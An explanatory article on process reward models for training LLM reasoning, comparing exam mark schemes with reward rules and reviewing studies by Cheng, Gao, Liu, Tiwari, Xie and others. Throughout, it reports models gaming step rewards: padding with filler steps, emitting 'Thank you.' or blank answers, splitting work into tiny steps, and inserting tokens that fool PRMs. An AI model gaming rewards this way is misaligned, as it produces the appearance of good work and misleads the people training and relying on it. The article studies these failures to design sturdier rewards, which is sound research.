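| Step | Label | Credit by summing | Credit by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The derivative must be zero | +1 | +3 | −1 |
| 2. The derivative is 3x² − 12x | −1 | +2 | −1 |
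| 3. So 3x(x − 4) = 0 | +1 | +3 | 0 |
| 4. So x = 0 or x = 4 | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| 5. The points are (0, 2) and (4, 6) | +1 | +1 | 0 |

When the step rewards are summed, the line that drops the 9 gets +2, because three correct lines follow it. With whole-prefix labels, it would get −4. Follow-through labels and summed rewards are each reasonable separately, but together they can reward a mistake. Using the minimum instead of the sum penalises the slip, but it also penalises the correct first step.

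Cheng and colleagues tested both rules with a PRM they had trained on PRM800K. In one example, a solution opened with three steps of planning, which the PRM scored highly, and then went wrong in the calculation. Summing made the planning more likely and the calculation less likely, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. Training collapsed after 25 training steps. By training step 80, average accuracy on five sets of problems had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Runs that used the minimum stayed stable for over 200 training steps.

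In practice Cheng and colleagues use a softened minimum, which weights each score r by exp(−r/0.1), so a step that scores 0.3 gets about 400 times the weight of one that scores 0.9. Jia and colleagues use similar weights to train a PRM from final answers alone. When they tried a strict version that used only the worst step's score, the PRM soon gave meaningful scores only at the end of a solution.

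### How models have exploited step rewards

The clearest case of padding comes from Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a small Qwen model with a reward for right answers plus the sum of a PRM's step scores. The model learned to follow a few sensible steps with a long series that contained only a word such as "ready" or "nothing", or an emoji. The PRM gave these steps low but positive scores, between about 0.1 and 0.2, and there was no limit on how many the model could collect. One solution earned a total of 146, whereas a right answer was worth 5 under the researchers' usual settings. Accuracy on MATH fell from 24.9% to 11.2% after one pass through the training data.

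The obvious remedies did not reliably work. When Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions on purpose, both averaging the scores and charging a fixed penalty per step could still favour a padded solution over the original. They had more success with two rules that limit the total:

- **Clip:** reward = min(score − η, 0), where η is a threshold. If η is 0.7, a step that scores 0.9 earns 0 and one that scores 0.3 earns −0.4.
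- **Delta:** reward = this step's score − the next step's score. When training adds up the rewards from any step onwards, the later scores cancel, leaving only that step's own score.

Under either rule, extra steps can't raise the total without limit. With Clip, a step can only lose credit, the reverse of positive marking, so a solver has an incentive to write fewer steps.

Cheng and colleagues saw this happen with their minimum rule. Whenever the PRM was the only source of reward, the model eventually stopped solving problems and wrote "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or left the answer empty. In the run they describe in detail, this began at about training step 270. The PRM scores each step without access to later ones, so the score can't reflect that no solution follows. An exam board that started from full marks and deducted for errors would likewise give a blank script full marks.

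The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that some models add many correct but unnecessary steps and others write very few.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a model on AIME competition problems using only a PRM's scores. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%, and the researchers attribute 43% of the rise to style. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters was never likely to solve many AIME problems, so the low accuracy matters less than the PRM's near-maximum scores.

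Tiwari and colleagues also searched directly for text that would fool three PRMs. Adding 100 tokens, often words like "Therefore" and "Thus", raised one small PRM's average score on flawed solutions from 0.24 to 0.95, but raised a larger PRM from the same family only from 0.29 to 0.35. For the third PRM, they used the lowest step score as the solution's score, and it fell. They attribute the fall to using the lowest score, but that PRM was also trained differently, and they inserted the text in a different place. It also often gave a solution the same high score after they replaced the question with an unrelated one.

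Rewarding the written reasoning can also make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer, a problem that *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls faithfulness bias.

### Exam rules as reward rules

Exam boards already limit several of these tricks. The table turns four of their rules into rules for a reward.

| Exam rule | Reward rule | What it encourages | How a model could exploit it |
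|---|---|---|---|
| An A mark needs its M mark | Credit a result only if the solution shows the method behind it | Showing the working | Writing a token method, then an answer from elsewhere |
| Each part of the answer has a maximum mark | Cap the credit for each idea | Covering all the ideas | Collecting the easy ideas and skipping the hard one |
| Repeating a point earns nothing more | Credit only the first step that meets a criterion | Moving on | Rewording a point so that it looks new |
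| Some work after an error earns less | Multiply later credit by a weight w below 1 | Avoiding errors, but carrying on after one | Making an early error that simplifies the rest |

The first rule is credit = M + M × A, where M and A are each 1 or 0. A solver who writes only the correct stationary points then gets nothing, instead of two accuracy marks. The rule fails if M is too easy to earn. If writing "differentiate and set to zero" earns M, a model can write that phrase before every guess. The sample rubric avoids this by requiring the solver to lower the power of x in at least two terms.

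A cap stops a model from earning credit for the same check ten times, but the model can still learn to stop at partial credit. In the five-mark scheme, a solver who finds the derivative, starts to solve the equation and then stops gets three marks. That is fair to an exam candidate, but in training it may teach the model to stop there if the last two marks are hard to get. A right answer should therefore earn clearly more than the highest score a wrong solution can get.

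Withholding credit for repetition removes the reason to repeat, but doesn't penalise it. It also requires a judge that can recognise the same idea in different words, which is harder than checking whether a line is true.

The last rule shows most clearly how a sound mark scheme can go wrong as a reward. Suppose a model that keeps all the terms of a difficult derivative solves the problem 40% of the time and otherwise gets stuck after the first of five steps. Its average score is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. If it drops an awkward term in step 2, it can always finish, and scores (1 + 3w)/5:

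| Weight on later steps, w | Score after dropping the term | Honest attempt, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

With full follow-through, training would favour dropping the term. The two approaches earn the same average reward when w is about 0.53, but that figure depends on the problem. If the honest attempt succeeded only 10% of the time, its average reward would be 0.28, and even a weight of 0.25 would be too high. No single weight is safe for every problem, so the reward also needs the Scottish condition that the later work must be about as difficult as before.

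### Rewarding the steps before an error

A simpler option is to give some credit before an error and none after it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use a PRM only to find the first error in solutions with wrong answers. Every token in a right solution gets 1. In a wrong solution, the tokens before the error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. Training then subtracts the average value across all the attempts at the same problem.

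Suppose a model makes four attempts, and every wrong one fails a fifth of the way through, as the stationary-points solution does if its steps are equally long. The table shows the credit the wrong attempts receive.

| Right attempts out of four | Outcome reward: whole wrong solution | This method: before the error | This method: from the error on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| 1 | −0.25 | +0.18 | −0.33 |
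| 2 | −0.50 | −0.05 | −0.55 |

When every attempt fails, an outcome reward gives them all the same score, so the model learns nothing. The step-label reward still encourages the correct opening and discourages the error. But when half the attempts succeed, even the correct opening gets slightly negative credit. For a more capable model, the researchers set these negative values to zero.

Wrong solutions often contain steps worth keeping. According to the PRM, 88% of a sample of 3,000 had at least one correct step before the first error, and the correct part made up 34% of the steps on average. Out of 30 AIME problems, the researchers also found eight that a model failed in all 32 attempts but could solve by continuing from a correct opening. This comparison favours the openings, because the model could try up to 32 of them with 32 continuations each, for up to 1,024 attempts instead of 32.

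The PRM does not need to be perfect, because only placing the first error too late rewards a mistake. Placing it too early withholds credit from some correct steps. On 1,700 wrong-answer solutions from ProcessBench, the PRM placed the first error at exactly the right step 63% of the time and too late 7% of the time.

The model still learned to exploit the reward by dividing its work into tiny steps, so that more correct text came before the step containing the error. It took 26 steps to solve a school algebra problem, including one that only restated a given equation. Liu, Yu and colleagues reduced this by giving no credit for the last part of the correct opening, equal in length to the question. For one model, average accuracy on eight test sets rose from 34.4% to 35.4%. Accuracy was similar when the correct opening was worth anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, but at 0.9 it fell to 33.0%, below the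 33.7% for standard outcome training. That supports keeping partial credit well below the reward for a right answer.

### Tying rubric items to steps

Xie and colleagues come closest to using a mark scheme as a reward. Their rubrics list key steps, worth +0.8 in total, known mistakes, worth −1.0, and optional insights, worth +1.0. Each total is fixed and split equally among the items of that type.

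If a rubric for the stationary-points question listed four key steps and one mistake (dropping a term from the derivative), each key step would add 0.2 and the mistake would subtract 1.0. The judge model counts each item once and assigns it to one step, so repeating a key step adds nothing.

The method then compares each step's credit with the credit for the same-numbered step in other attempts. If every attempt earns the same credit at step 1, that credit has no effect on training. Similarly, an exam mark that every student earns doesn't change the ranking. When the researchers removed this comparison, the model put all its reasoning into a single step that received all the credit, and average accuracy fell from 72.5% to 56.8%.

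Comparing steps by number can mismatch them, because one solver may differentiate in step 1 and another in step 2. The method may then compare a derivative with a restatement of the question. The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with human annotators about whether the solution met the criterion on 89% of 664 items, but when both named a step, they chose the same one only 81% of the time.

Even so, with the same rubrics and judge, tying rubric items to steps worked better than giving the whole solution one score. Average accuracy was 3.6 points higher for an 8-billion-parameter model and 2.8 points higher for a 32-billion-parameter model. The reasoning may have improved too. On AIME 2025, 14 of 30 solutions had a right answer and no wrong steps, compared with 10 of 29, but the sample is small and another model judged the steps.

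The researchers count repeated headings and paragraphs as looping, and by that definition the model already looped in 56.8% of attempts before this training. Self-correction phrases are therefore better evidence of how the reward changed the model. They rose from 0.9 per solution to 25.4 when the reward was the overall rubric score, and to 14.8 when credit was tied to steps.

### Outcome reward alone

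Some developers prefer to avoid step rewards altogether. A later edition of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning with simple rules that compared answers, ran code and checked the format. DeepSeek added learned reward models only later, for more general tasks. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* lists practical objections to PRMs: steps are hard to define and judge, and a PRM needs retraining as the model changes.

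*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that during training with a learned reward model for helpfulness, the reward rose while performance on programming problems fell. That model scored whole responses, so the result is evidence against learned rewards in general but not specifically against step rewards. The paper also reports that an early version of R1, trained with only rule-based rewards, improved from about 55% to 90% on the hardest problems in MATH.

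A step reward also takes more work to specify. Checking a number against an answer key takes no subject expertise or careful annotation, but *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that accurate step rewards need both.

The case for adding step rewards is that they give the model more information from each attempt. Cheng and colleagues' training with a process reward model needed about 30% as many training steps as outcome training to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems. Outcome rewards also don't help with proofs, which have no final answer to check.

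The table compares average accuracy in four studies. Their test sets differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. All the refined versions include some reward for right answers.

| Study and model | Outcome reward only | Simple process reward | Refined process reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, Qwen2-1.5B | 30.6% | 11.2% (summed scores) | 31.4% (Clip and Delta) |
| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3% | About 30% (summed scores) | 53.3% (minimum) |
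| Liu, Yu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 31.8% (mean score) | 35.4% (steps before the error) |
| Xie and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 67.3% | 69.0% (one rubric score) | 72.5% (items tied to steps) |

In three of the four studies, the simple version did worse than outcome reward alone. The refined versions all did better, but some of the gains are less impressive than they look:

- In Cheng and colleagues' study, nine-tenths of the five-point gain comes from one competition set, AMC 2023. The scores on that set imply that it has 40 problems, so the difference is nine more solved. On two other models, the gains were 3.8 and 2.7 points.
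- Liu, Yu and colleagues' usual baseline scores 33.7%, but their method also drops a step that rescales the rewards. The table uses a baseline without that step, which reduces the gain from 1.7 points to 1.4.
- Xie and colleagues used GPT-5, a much stronger model, to write the rubrics from its own right and wrong solutions. The outcome-only model had no such help. In programming, where tests check the result, their method beat outcome reward by 1.9 points on one benchmark, roughly matched it on two and did slightly worse on the fourth.

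Liu, Yu and colleagues also used the share of a solution before the first error as a baseline reward, and it did worse than outcome reward on two of three models. But with the paper's printed settings, a wrong solution's reward never exceeds 0.00005, so the result is weak evidence of how well a larger reward of this kind would work.

Even a small number of checked answers can help a lot. Cheng and colleagues got their 53.3% with answers for only 800 of 8,000 problems, compared with 49.3% when the PRM was the only source of reward. The checked answers also prevented the collapse into empty replies, since "Thank you." never matches a correct answer.

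Checking answers does not catch everything. In another run with both kinds of reward, the researchers doubled the weight on the PRM's scores, and the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in right answers. The answer checker marked them correct, the PRM did not penalize them, and training collapsed within five steps.

### Choosing among finished solutions

A PRM is less likely to be fooled when a developer uses it only to choose among finished solutions. Suppose a model writes something that fools the PRM once in a million attempts. If the PRM chooses the best of 16 solutions, the chance that one of them contains the trick is about 0.0016%. At that rate, the trick would turn up about four times in 4 million training attempts. Each time, the high reward would make the model more likely to use it again.

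Cheng and colleagues used the same PRM to choose among solutions and to provide the reward in training. When it chose among 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem, it picked a correct answer 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the most common answer. In training, it gave high scores to empty replies. Gao and colleagues likewise found that reward models that choose solutions well may fail to help training, or even harm it.

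Choosing among solutions by their PRM scores carries some risk. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* cites a proof that selecting by an imperfect score will often eventually reduce real performance. A larger pool of solutions makes this more likely, because there are more chances for the PRM to score a bad solution highest.

Good results on the usual tests therefore don't show that a PRM is ready to supply rewards. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that those tests measure how well a PRM ranks solutions or finds errors, not how it behaves when a model optimises its solutions against the score. A developer can test this with a short training run on problems with known answers, keeping the answers out of the reward. If the PRM's scores keep rising while accuracy stalls or falls, the model has probably started to exploit them.
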